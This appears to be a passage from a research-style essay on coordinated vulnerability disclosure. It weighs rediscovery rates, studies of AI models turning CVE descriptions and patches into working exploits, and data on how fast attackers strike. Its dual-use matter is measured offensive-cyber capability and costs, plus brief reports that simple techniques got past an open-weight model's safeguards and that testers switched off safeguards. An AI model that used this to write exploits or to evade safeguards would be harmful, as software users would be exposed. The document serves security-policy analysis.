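To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that each remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next, so two people will rarely find the same one if the supply is large. For 1,391 flaws in a public database, Rescorla measured the time from the release that introduced each flaw to its discovery. Discovery did not slow significantly in three of four yearly groups, though a slowdown would be expected if finders were using up a limited supply. An exponential curve fitted to the whole set gave an average of 48.6 months to discovery, or about a 22 percent chance in any year. Rescorla considered this fit biased in favour of publishing.

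If discovery follows that curve, somebody eventually finds every flaw, but silence still postpones the harm. Rescorla discounted future harm at 3 percent a year and calculated that discovery by an attacker would have to cause 12 percent more harm than publication for publishing to be worthwhile. At a 12 percent discount rate, the figure rose to 52 percent. Rescorla conceded that the database was of poor quality and that the results did not prove that searching for flaws is useless.

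The assumption of random order drew objections early. In June 2004, in a mailing-list thread with the same title as Rescorla (2004), *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Thor Lancelot Simon argued that people experienced in a field tend to think alike. Rescorla replied that this did not mean they would find the same bugs.

A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* counted independent rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Ozment picked out flaws credited to more than one reporter and checked with the reporters or their published accounts that they had worked independently. Of 182 flaws with a credited reporter, 14 (7.7 percent) had two or three independent finders, all of whom reported before Microsoft released its patch. The reasons Ozment suggested for the overlap included that finders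 use similar tools, that the security-critical part of a product may be small, and that a newly recognised kind of mistake prompts people to look for examples of it.

Ozment's count shows that rediscovery isn't negligible, but it doesn't reverse Rescorla's inequality. With *p* at 7.7 percent, secret attacks would have to do twelve times as much damage as the public wave to reverse it. The stronger reply is that an unreported flaw can stay in a product for years, so *p* keeps growing. Rescorla also acknowledged that faster patching would reduce *W* and make publishing more attractive.

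Rescorla asked whether to report a flaw at all. A finder who has already told the maintainer faces the narrower question of whether the flaw will stay secret until the patch is released.

### Two rates from 2017

Two larger studies in 2017 reported rates that look incompatible. RAND examined 207 exploits that a single private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used bug reports for three large products and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and limited the sample almost entirely to flaws of high or critical severity.

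| | Sample | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 207 exploits | Others find the flaw and it becomes public | 5.76% in a median year, 0.87% in a median 90 days |
| Herr and colleagues, all products | 2,679 flaws | A second party reports the flaw | 12.7% |
| Chrome | 1,798 flaws | Same | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 flaws | Same | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 flaws | Same | 21.9% |
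| OpenSSL | 57 flaws | Same | 3.5% |

Some of the difference comes from the kinds of flaws studied. RAND believed its exploits resembled what a sophisticated state might hold, whereas bug reports include many flaws that are easier to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay people to report flaws), told Herr and colleagues that it saw duplicates for 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1 percent in the second grade of severity and 25.8 percent in the third.

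The two studies also compared different pairs of finders. Herr and colleagues counted cases where any two separate parties found the same flaw, including two bounty hunters studying the same browser, or one hunter and Google's automated testing system. RAND compared a private group with people who publish, and these may use different techniques and search different code. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that RAND studied how well an intelligence agency's stock of flaws holds up against public discovery, while their own study examined the risk that any second party finds a flaw.

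The estimated rate also depends on what counts as a rediscovery. The first version of *Taking Stock* put the rate at 15 to 20 percent. Herr and colleagues lowered it after finding that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports from Google's testing system or from one person. Counts can also miss real rediscoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one, so it isn't among the rediscoveries.

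RAND's data also support a higher rate than the one people usually quote. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, RAND estimated an average life of 6.9 years, assuming a constant risk of exposure. That implies a yearly risk of 1 − exp(−1/6.9), or 13.5 percent, close to the rate from bug reports. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months. The usual figure, 5.76 percent, is a median across yearly intervals for the whole stock. The 6.9 years comes from following each exploit from the day the group found the flaw, so it is closer to the situation of someone who has just found one.

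### From a yearly rate to a 90-day secret

If a flaw has a yearly rediscovery rate *r* and the risk is the same every day, the chance that nobody else finds it within *t* days is (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365). The first three rows below use measured rates, and the last two use hypothetical ones.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Still secret after 30 days | After 45 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (RAND) | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
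| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 98.9% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| 21.9% (Android) | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 91.8% | 84.3% |
| 90% | 82.8% | 75.3% | 56.7% |

The risk of a duplicate report is higher early on, so even at the old rates the risk within a 90-day window is greater than this arithmetic suggests. For Chrome, Herr and colleagues found that a second party had reported 6.9 percent of flaws within a month, 9.5 percent within three months and 10.2 percent within a year. Spreading that 10.2 percent evenly over the year would put only 0.9 percent in the first month and 2.6 percent in the first three. Even with the higher early risk, a Chrome flaw had about a 90 percent chance of going three months without a duplicate.

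Duplicates may cluster because something like a new release or a new technique draws several people to the same code at once. Some of the clustering comes from the method, since a flaw patched in week five can't be reported again in week ten. Either way, a shorter disclosure window helps less than the table suggests. By Chrome's figures, cutting it from 90 days to 30 would have avoided duplicates for only about 2.6 percent of flaws, because most duplicates arrived in the first month.

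### Duplicate reports in 2026

All these rates predate language models that can find serious flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve and gives this as one reason for shortening its deadlines, but the company published no figure.

The best-known case comes from Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Anand reported in April 2026 that a flaw in an online store let anyone complete a purchase without paying. The vendor replied that ten people had already reported it, all within about six weeks. If people kept finding such a flaw at that pace, the chance that its first finder would remain the only one for 30 days would be less than one in a thousand. But one striking case is weak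 evidence about the average flaw. Herr and colleagues' records, which end in 2017, already included a flaw with 11 duplicate reports.

Maintainers who see many reports provide better evidence. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers using AI find the same flaws at once, "often on the same day". Tom's Hardware reports that submissions go to a private list, where reporters can't see what others have sent. This makes it less likely that they are copying one another, but it also means people keep reporting flaws the maintainers have already fixed.

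Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote on an open-source security mailing list that independent groups using language models had reported the same issue before an embargo ended. Another participant in the thread had argued that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

Not everyone on the list agreed. One contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had seen "little evidence" of duplicates after reporting about a dozen flaws to one major project. If the true rate were still 12.7 percent, twelve reports would include no duplicates about one time in five. If it were a third, that would happen less than one time in a hundred. These reports are some evidence against a very high rate at that project, but they can't show whether the rate has risen. No bounty programme or open-source project seems to have published a 2026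 rate counted in the same way as the 2017 figures.

### Why similar models find the same flaws

The random-order assumption is much less plausible when many finders use the same few models. Imagine a program with 100 flaws and two finders who each find ten. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the second finder has a 10 percent chance of finding any particular flaw that the first one found. Now suppose that 20 of the flaws are easier to find with these models, so that each finder has a 40 percent chance of finding each of those and a 2.5 percent chance of finding each of the other 80. Each finder still finds ten on average, but the chance that the second has also found a given one of the first finder's flaws more than triples, to about 33 percent.

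In tests on real code, AI models tended to find the same known vulnerabilities each time. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each model five times over the same code. Of the known vulnerabilities that a model found at least once, it found 85 percent in every run. Only 14 percent of its additional reports recurred every time, and many of those may have been false alarms.

*PROBE* (2026) compares models on many kinds of bugs that human maintainers had fixed. Another model found a bug 87 percent of the time when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had found it in all nine of its runs, and 5 percent of the time when Luna had never found it. For most types of bug, Luna's runs also agreed with each other several times more than they agreed with the human findings. A flaw that a person found by an unusual line of thought may therefore be about as safe from rediscovery as it was in 2017, while one that a popular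 model reports on every run probably isn't secret. Finders can roughly tell which kind they have by running several models over the code and counting how often the flaw turns up.

AI models find only some of the flaws that other models find. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), researchers took six flaws linked to public accounts of Anthropic's Mythos model and told three other models which file to examine. GPT-5.5 rediscovered two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 one and Kimi K2 none. Stronger models have appeared since then, and repeated attempts also make rediscovery more likely. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests models less capable than the leading ones on flaws that an AI system had found in heavily reviewed software such as OpenSSL. Together the models rediscovered most of the flaws, but no single run did. Four passes by the same model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one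 pass, depending on the model, and spreading the passes across different models found even more.

### Honest duplicates and silent attackers

Attackers don't file reports, so these counts include only duplicates that someone chose to report to the maintainer. Bounties draw honest researchers to the products that pay, and attackers may be looking elsewhere. Attackers also need flaws they can use, whereas a researcher may earn credit for one that would be very hard to exploit. But *HoF-Bench* suggests that an attacker without access to the best models could still find many of the same flaws with weaker ones.

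Rediscovery by honest finders can protect users. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, ties the value of a report partly to the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw before another honest finder reported it. If ten honest people are about to find a flaw, the maintainer will hear of it soon even if the first finder says nothing. But when that many people are close to finding a flaw, it is also less likely to still be secret.

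Anand asked how many others had found the store's flaw and kept quiet. The answer depends on what share of finders are hostile, which nobody has measured. If one finder in fifty is hostile, and hostile and honest finders turn up in random order, there is about a 20 percent chance that a hostile one found the flaw before the eleventh honest report. If one in ten is hostile, the chance is about 69 percent.

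## How well AI turns descriptions and patches into working attacks

The second premise of the argument for withholding is that outsiders cannot reconstruct the withheld details in useful time. Whether that is true depends on how much information they start with. Researchers have tested AI models with bare descriptions, with patches, and with descriptions plus the surrounding code. To succeed, the model only had to make a program crash in some experiments, but had to take control in others.

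Automated reconstruction is older than language models. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues built a system that compared the old and patched versions of five Microsoft programs and generated inputs that triggered the repaired flaws, often within minutes. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues describe such systems as precise but rarely transferable from one type of flaw to another. Language models are less specialised. In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave an agent running on GPT-4 a set of 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of them (87 percent) when it had the CVE description and one (7 percent) when it didn't. The difference is far too large to be chance, though the agent could also search the web and may have read more than the description.

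### From a rumour

Evidence is most limited for announcements that reveal only that a flaw exists or roughly where it is. In the test of Mythos-linked flaws, knowing which file to examine was usually not enough. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, has described agents finding a bug when given only its general subject, but one success doesn't show how often agents with the same hint would fail.

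The best models can now find flaws in some software without a description or patch to work from. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, one run of the company's automated pipeline validated and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw would let an ordinary user gain powers they aren't supposed to have. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

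A rumour helps even an attacker who could search without one, because it narrows the search. If the cost of a search is proportional to the amount of code, and a rumour points to a component that makes up 2 percent of the kernel, an equally thorough search of that component would cost about $24,000. The search might also turn up other flaws, and the attacker might not know or care which one the rumour described.

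### From a description

In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could write a proof of concept from the description in a CVE record. They used 100 flaws in open-source web applications, with CVE records from 2017 to 2024, and then gave the models more information in stages.

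| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The description | 8% | 8% |
| The description and the patch | 13% | 20% |
| Those and the full text of the changed files | 21% | 34% |
| Those and the other functions that matter to the flaw | 38% | 54% |
| All of that, with guided reasoning and feedback | 68% | 72% |

In the eight cases where a description alone was enough to produce a working attack, the description was unusually informative. Three already explained how to exploit the flaw. The other five clearly identified the cause, for instance by naming the vulnerable component and parameter, and the code had no further check that would have blocked the attack. With vaguer descriptions, both models might well have failed in all eight cases.

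Most of the failures came more from missing information than from weak reasoning. In 81 percent of GPT-4o's failures and 86 percent of DeepSeek-R1's, the model lacked the code that shows how a visitor to the site reaches the flawed part of it. Zhao and colleagues picked out that code by hand for the later stages. Anyone can look it up in open-source software, and an agent that can read the whole project could find it without help. The later rows are therefore probably a better guide than the 8 percent to what an agent could do with a description today, although the researchers used the patch to choose the relevant code.

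The scoring also required much more consistency than an attacker needs. In the first three rows, a flaw counted only if all three of a model's attempts worked. An attacker can test each attempt and needs only one to work. If each attempt has an even chance of working, all three succeed 12.5 percent of the time, but at least one succeeds 87.5 percent. The models are also old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so by the end of 2026 one was about two and a half years old and the other nearly two.

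Agents that gathered information for themselves did better, and on more recent flaws. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which several language-model agents share the work. Some collect public information about a flaw, some rebuild the vulnerable software, and others write an exploit and a test to confirm it. The framework reproduced 428 of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, or 51 percent, at an average cost of $2.77 each. The paper compares this with an earlier project in which people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, almost ten hours apiece. Working alone, without the framework, OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, could not complete the whole task for any flaw.

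The framework starts from a CVE entry, but it also follows the entry's links and uses any patches, advisories and published proofs of concept it finds, so the 51 percent is not a success rate for descriptions alone. For some flaws, it was adapting an exploit that somebody had already released. The result is therefore better evidence about cost than about how well AI can reconstruct withheld details. Ullah and colleagues also cite a finding from the earlier manual project that missing fields in a CVE record can lower people's success rate by up to 44 percent.

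Chen and colleagues varied the information more finely, using six levels from the bare description to official metadata, security advisories and related material on the code-hosting site GitHub. They asked 17 models to draft exploits for 68 flaws. Scores rose substantially when the models received the official metadata, and further material added less. On the 46 flaws that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, o3 scored highest, with 17.0 out of 26 points, and GPT-4o scored 7.1.

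Nobody ran these exploits. GPT-5.2, itself one of the 17 models, compared each draft with a published exploit and awarded points for accuracy, but also for qualities such as clear documentation and avoiding damage. On the two criteria closest to whether an attack would work, precise targeting and reproducibility, o3 earned 6.3 out of 10 points. A model that had memorized the published exploit would also score well. The scores are useful for comparing models and seeing which kinds of information help them, but not for estimating the share of flaws an attacker could exploit.

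In the same study, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on exploits for more than 4,500 other flaws. Its score on the remote-command flaws rose from 6.6 to 9.4, above GPT-4o's. This matters for anyone relying on AI companies to refuse requests to write exploits. But its score on flaws that let an attacker read files outside the permitted folder fell from 13.5 to 10.2, so the training didn't make it better at attacks in general.

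### From a patch

A finder who withholds only the exploit code relies on the patch being hard to read. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested this assumption on flaws that Mozilla and Microsoft had recently fixed (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026).

The researchers gave six models 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The models saw which lines of code had changed, the name of the component and Mozilla's severity rating, but not the advisory or the finder's proof of concept. The researchers also tested 21 patches for the Windows kernel. Microsoft keeps that source code secret, so the models had to compare compiled programs, using Microsoft's short public advisory as a guide. The models had three attempts at each flaw.

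| Model | Firefox flaws triggered | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws triggered | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 | 18 of 21 | 8 |

To trigger a flaw, the model had to crash the vulnerable version, which showed that it had found the mistake. An exploit in the Firefox test had to read a secret file that JavaScript normally can't reach, and one in the Windows test had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had triggered only two of the 18 Firefox flaws.

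Mythos Preview triggered its first Firefox flaw in about 12 minutes and had its first exploit in just under an hour. It finished all eight Firefox exploits in roughly 12 hours. The median Firefox patch in the sample had been public for 19 days before Mozilla shipped it to users. On Windows, the model triggered all 18 flaws within six hours, not counting about two hours of preparatory processing. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues compared these results with a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

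The times are for the fastest successful attempt at each flaw, measured as if work on all the flaws had started at the same time. They also exclude the flaws that the model never exploited, which were more than half in both tests. For those flaws the second premise held, at least against that model with that budget. Withholding details for 14 days saved 11.2 days of exposure per machine when users took 30 days on average to patch. If attackers can instead exploit 8 of 18 flaws after half a day and need the full 14 days for the rest, a rough calculation puts the average saving at about 6.4 days. That is a large loss, but more than half of the benefit remains.

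Existing ratings don't help a finder much in predicting which flaws AI will be unable to exploit. Microsoft publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it had put 14 of the 21 flaws in its two lowest categories. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, compared with five of the other seven. It also built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

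Mythos Preview was also more reliable than the other models. In a further test with 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it triggered seven of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 triggered only one that consistently. An attacker with an unreliable model has to pay for many failed attempts, but these require more money than skilled attention because software can check automatically whether a program has crashed.

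### With a model anyone can download

Few attackers could have repeated those tests in June 2026. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Xiao and colleagues had switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM 5.3. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested it for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026).

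A team gave GLM 5.3 the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. This included fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped. The model compromised all six versions. Just visiting a web page would have exposed files on the visitor's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the team allowed up to 48.

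Because Firefox has several layers of protection, the attacks on its most recent versions worked only by combining a flaw learned from a published fix with another that nobody had published. The team reported this extra flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October, and future attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent about as much on them. The $1,000 figure also covers only the last part of the work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment and finding out what worked. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that.

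The Epoch AI team encountered no safeguards from any of the companies that hosted the model, including Z.ai itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that comparison.

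The gap between restricted and freely available models is now a matter of months. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that drew on more than 50,000 sources, cite a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM 5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent. Mythos Preview had reached its partners only four months before GLM 5.3 came out. Broader measurements give slightly longer delays:

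- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put two open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in July 2026. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for GLM 5.3.
- Lbath and colleagues estimate about 8 months from twelve security benchmarks.

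Those delays are shorter than the time some users take to patch, as the years of break-ins through *phf* showed. If only a restricted model can turn a given patch into an exploit today, a free one will probably be able to do it before the slowest users have installed the patch.

### Reports from outside the laboratory

Anand, who had reported the store flaw, tried a smaller version of the same experiment in 2026, after React, a widely used library for building websites, announced a group of security patches. The Decoder reported that Anand went from patch to working exploit in 30 minutes. AI did most of the work of understanding the change and writing the code, and Anand ran the result only against a test application on a private machine. The exploit could stop a site from responding but could not take it over, though Anand thought the underlying flaw might allow more. Mythos Preview took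 about as long to produce its first crashes, which are roughly what Anand's exploit achieved. Anand is also a professional who knew what to look for in the notice.

Madhavapeddy reports an even shorter interval of about ten minutes between developers sharing a fix and the arrival of probes, which are requests that test whether a machine has a particular flaw. That is quicker than any finished exploit in the experiments, but a probe can be much simpler because it only has to detect the flaw. Machines on the internet also receive automated probes all the time, so the interval alone doesn't show that the senders had read the fix or used AI. Madhavapeddy evidently took the risk seriously. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the responses he has proposed include developing software in private.

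An earlier and more serious flaw in React, known as React2Shell, let a stranger run commands on a server. The maintainers released a patch on 3 December 2025, and Lachlan Davidson, who had reported the flaw, initially withheld his exploit. Within hours, other people began posting supposed proofs of concept. Many were apparently written with AI, and many did not work. Davidson warned that some succeeded only against applications whose developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions, which was unrelated to the real flaw. A working proof of concept became public on 4 December, and Davidson then released his original.

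Withholding the details kept a working exploit out of public view for about a day. It may have delayed skilled attackers for less time, since they had no reason to publish their exploits. Attack attempts began within hours of the announcement, although Amazon's security team noticed that many attackers were using the broken code. The case is weak evidence about what AI adds, because experienced researchers were studying the patch at the same time and could probably have written the exploit without AI.

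Researchers have to run an exploit before they count it as working. Code written by a model can look right and still fail, and it can even appear to work if the test application is set up badly. Broken exploits can waste attackers' time, but they can also mislead defenders. An administrator who tries one on a server and sees nothing happen might conclude that the server is safe.

### Training data, defences and crashes

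A model that seems to reconstruct an exploit may be reproducing one from its training data. This is a concern for the web flaws that Zhao and colleagues used, some of which had been public for years before either model existed. It is a greater concern for the study by Chen and colleagues, who took their reference exploits from a public website. In the web study the effect was probably small. A model that had memorised an exploit should often have been able to reproduce it from the description, but descriptions alone produced only 8 successes in 100. Public databases also accepted 23 of the new proofs of concept, which suggests that the databases lacked good ones for those flaws.

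The patch experiments of 2026 largely avoid the problem. The Windows flaws are newer than the tested models' training data, and the Firefox versions in the Epoch AI test were released after GLM 5.3.

The defences that the experiments left out are harder to allow for. Xiao and colleagues ran Firefox's JavaScript engine separately from the rest of the browser, so their exploits did not have to get past the further protections that hindered GLM 5.3. Their Windows exploits assumed that the attacker could already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real attacker also needs time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Withholding technical details does little to lengthen these steps, which will account for most of the remaining delay if AI makes writing the exploit nearly instantaneous.

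Comparing the models by crashes alone understates their differences. On Windows, Opus 4.8 triggered almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview but turned none of its crashes into an exploit. On the ladder of detail, that step separates a proof of concept from a finished exploit. A finder who publishes a proof of concept but withholds the exploit is relying on that step being difficult, and it is the step at which the strongest of these models improved most.

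Lbath and colleagues place these results in a longer trend. In early 2024, language models mostly carried out individual steps that people had specified. By the middle of 2025, agents could take a suspected flaw and prove it was real without human help, and by April 2026 agents using open-weight models could do the same. The survey rates a system's work as expert when its results hold up about as often as an expert's would. This rating covers only the results a system delivers, not the flaws it gives up on, so an agent can be rated expert and still fail to exploit most of the flaws it is given.

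The survey also found that the time from disclosure to recorded attack has not noticeably shortened. Either few attackers use these models the way the experiments did, or the public records don't include the attacks of those who do.

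## How fast attackers and defenders now move

Withholding details only delays attackers, and the third premise of the argument for it is that defenders use the delay. In experiments, AI has turned patches for some flaws into working exploits within hours. If attackers were doing this routinely, they would be attacking more flaws, and sooner after disclosure. Records of real attacks up to late 2026 show that attackers are targeting more flaws, though sources disagree about how many more, but there is little sign that they are attacking sooner. Most users still take weeks or months to patch, so a delay of a few hours protects almost none of them.

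### What time-to-exploit measures

The usual measure of attackers' speed is *time-to-exploit*, the number of days from a starting point, normally the patch's release, to the first known attack. Google's Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, publishes the best-known series. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the company's announcement of its annual report, gives an estimated mean of −7 days for 2025. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

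The mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers usually strike after the patch. Suppose that attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, eight of them 5 days after the patch (n-days) and two of them 60 days before it (zero-days). The mean is −8 days, although the median is 5 days after the patch. If the next year has three zero-days and seven n-days with the same timings, the mean drops to −14.5 days even though no one has reconstructed anything faster. The mean also drops if investigators discover that an old zero-day attack began earlier than they had thought.

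Time-to-exploit also leaves out every flaw that nobody attacks. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, found that attackers had used only 1 percent of the flaws with 2025 CVE records by the end of that year. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Rapid7 figure for the third quarter of 2026 that has the same limit. The 71 percent is a share of the flaws that attackers used, so it isn't the chance that a newly disclosed flaw will be attacked within a week.

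Medians are less sensitive than means to a few long-running zero-days, and they have barely changed. Lbath and colleagues examined flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited flaws within 90 days of their CVE record. The median delay from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30 percent were in the catalogue by the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, slightly later than the median of 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

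AI also probably didn't cause most of the fall in Mandiant's mean, which had already dropped to 5 days by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

For a finder, the −7 days figure is mainly relevant to the first premise, that no attacker already has the secret. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 all began as zero-days. Even when one attacker has the secret, the details could be useful to others. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the patch, and three more began exploiting it afterwards. Unless the later groups got the exploit from the earlier ones, they had to work it out themselves, and withholding details could have slowed them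 down.

### Google's count of attacked flaws

The strongest evidence that attacks have increased comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September. Its main result is that attackers exploited 141 flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*, The Record). Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the monthly figures.

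| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the difference) | about 2.5 | about 7 |

Faster reconstruction would raise the count in the bottom row, which nearly tripled. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare versions of a program and to study patches, announcements and proofs of concept, but they don't show that AI caused the rise. An earlier report from the same group, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), offers another explanation that would produce the same counts. It described a shrinking gap between the disclosure of n-days and their widespread use, and linked it to Chinese espionage groups that were getting better at developing exploits and sharing them with one another.

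In one of Google's examples, from February 2026, BeyondTrust disclosed a serious flaw in its remote-access software that an AI agent run by the company Hacktron AI had found. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more were doing so by the seventh day. If the finder had published a finished exploit on day 30, as Project Zero's rule allows, it would have appeared at least three weeks after all six groups began their attacks.

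VulnCheck's data show no comparable rise in early attacks. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts about 200 flaws attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. VulnCheck's list is several times longer than Google's and includes many flaws in add-ons for WordPress website software. Google's list is mostly zero-days and extends two months later. A rise in attacks on the serious flaws that organised groups prefer could therefore be obvious in Google's data but hard to see in VulnCheck's.

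Every such count depends on somebody noticing the attack. VulnCheck runs decoy copies of popular software to attract attackers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five flaws in VulnCheck's decoys of OpenEMR, a free health-record system, within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE identifiers on 8 November. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, from only 12 internet addresses. None of the flaws was in CISA's catalogue, the source of the steady medians that Lbath and colleagues report. Those medians might not show an increase in speed if the fastest attacks tend to be on software that CISA doesn't list.

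### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

In May 2026 Google reported that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI produced. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

This was a zero-day, so the attacker had no patch to study. We can therefore learn little about reconstruction from it, but it does weaken the first premise, because a finder's silence cannot slow an attacker who finds the flaw without help. It is only one case, and the overall zero-day counts don't yet show many more like it. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, though they could count only attacks that had been detected and disclosed. In Google's September data, attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026 alone, but the average over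 the previous seven months was about nine a month, only slightly above the 2025 rate.

### A steady share of a growing total

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Cornelißen also reports VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4 percent.

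If attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent of flaws, the number they exploit would rise from about 670 when there are 48,150 flaws to about 1,400 when there are 100,222. The risk from any one flaw would be the same, but users would have about twice as many dangerous flaws to repair.

The actual rise seems to have been much smaller, because the share was falling. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4 percent of the records from those months, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list in 2025, an average of 442 per half-year, so the number of exploited flaws grew by about 12 percent. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's list with several others, had 674 listings for the first eight months of 2026, about the same monthly pace.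 That pace would have had to more than triple after August for attackers to have exploited 1.4 percent of the November total.

Zero Day Clock never divides the number of exploited flaws by the number of CVE records. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, so the number of records has grown partly for reasons unrelated to attacks. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide than the share, although it will also rise as investigators discover attacks they missed.

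Attackers have so far found flaws discovered with AI no more attractive than other flaws. VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent. One of its researchers said in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

Even if attacks have risen only slightly, defenders have many more records to sort through. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 new CVE records in January 2026 and 16,949 in October. Attackers will target few of those flaws, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Google's risk ratings narrow the search somewhat. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google rated 131 new flaws as high-risk in January and 350 in August, about 3 percent of the August total.

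### How long maintainers take

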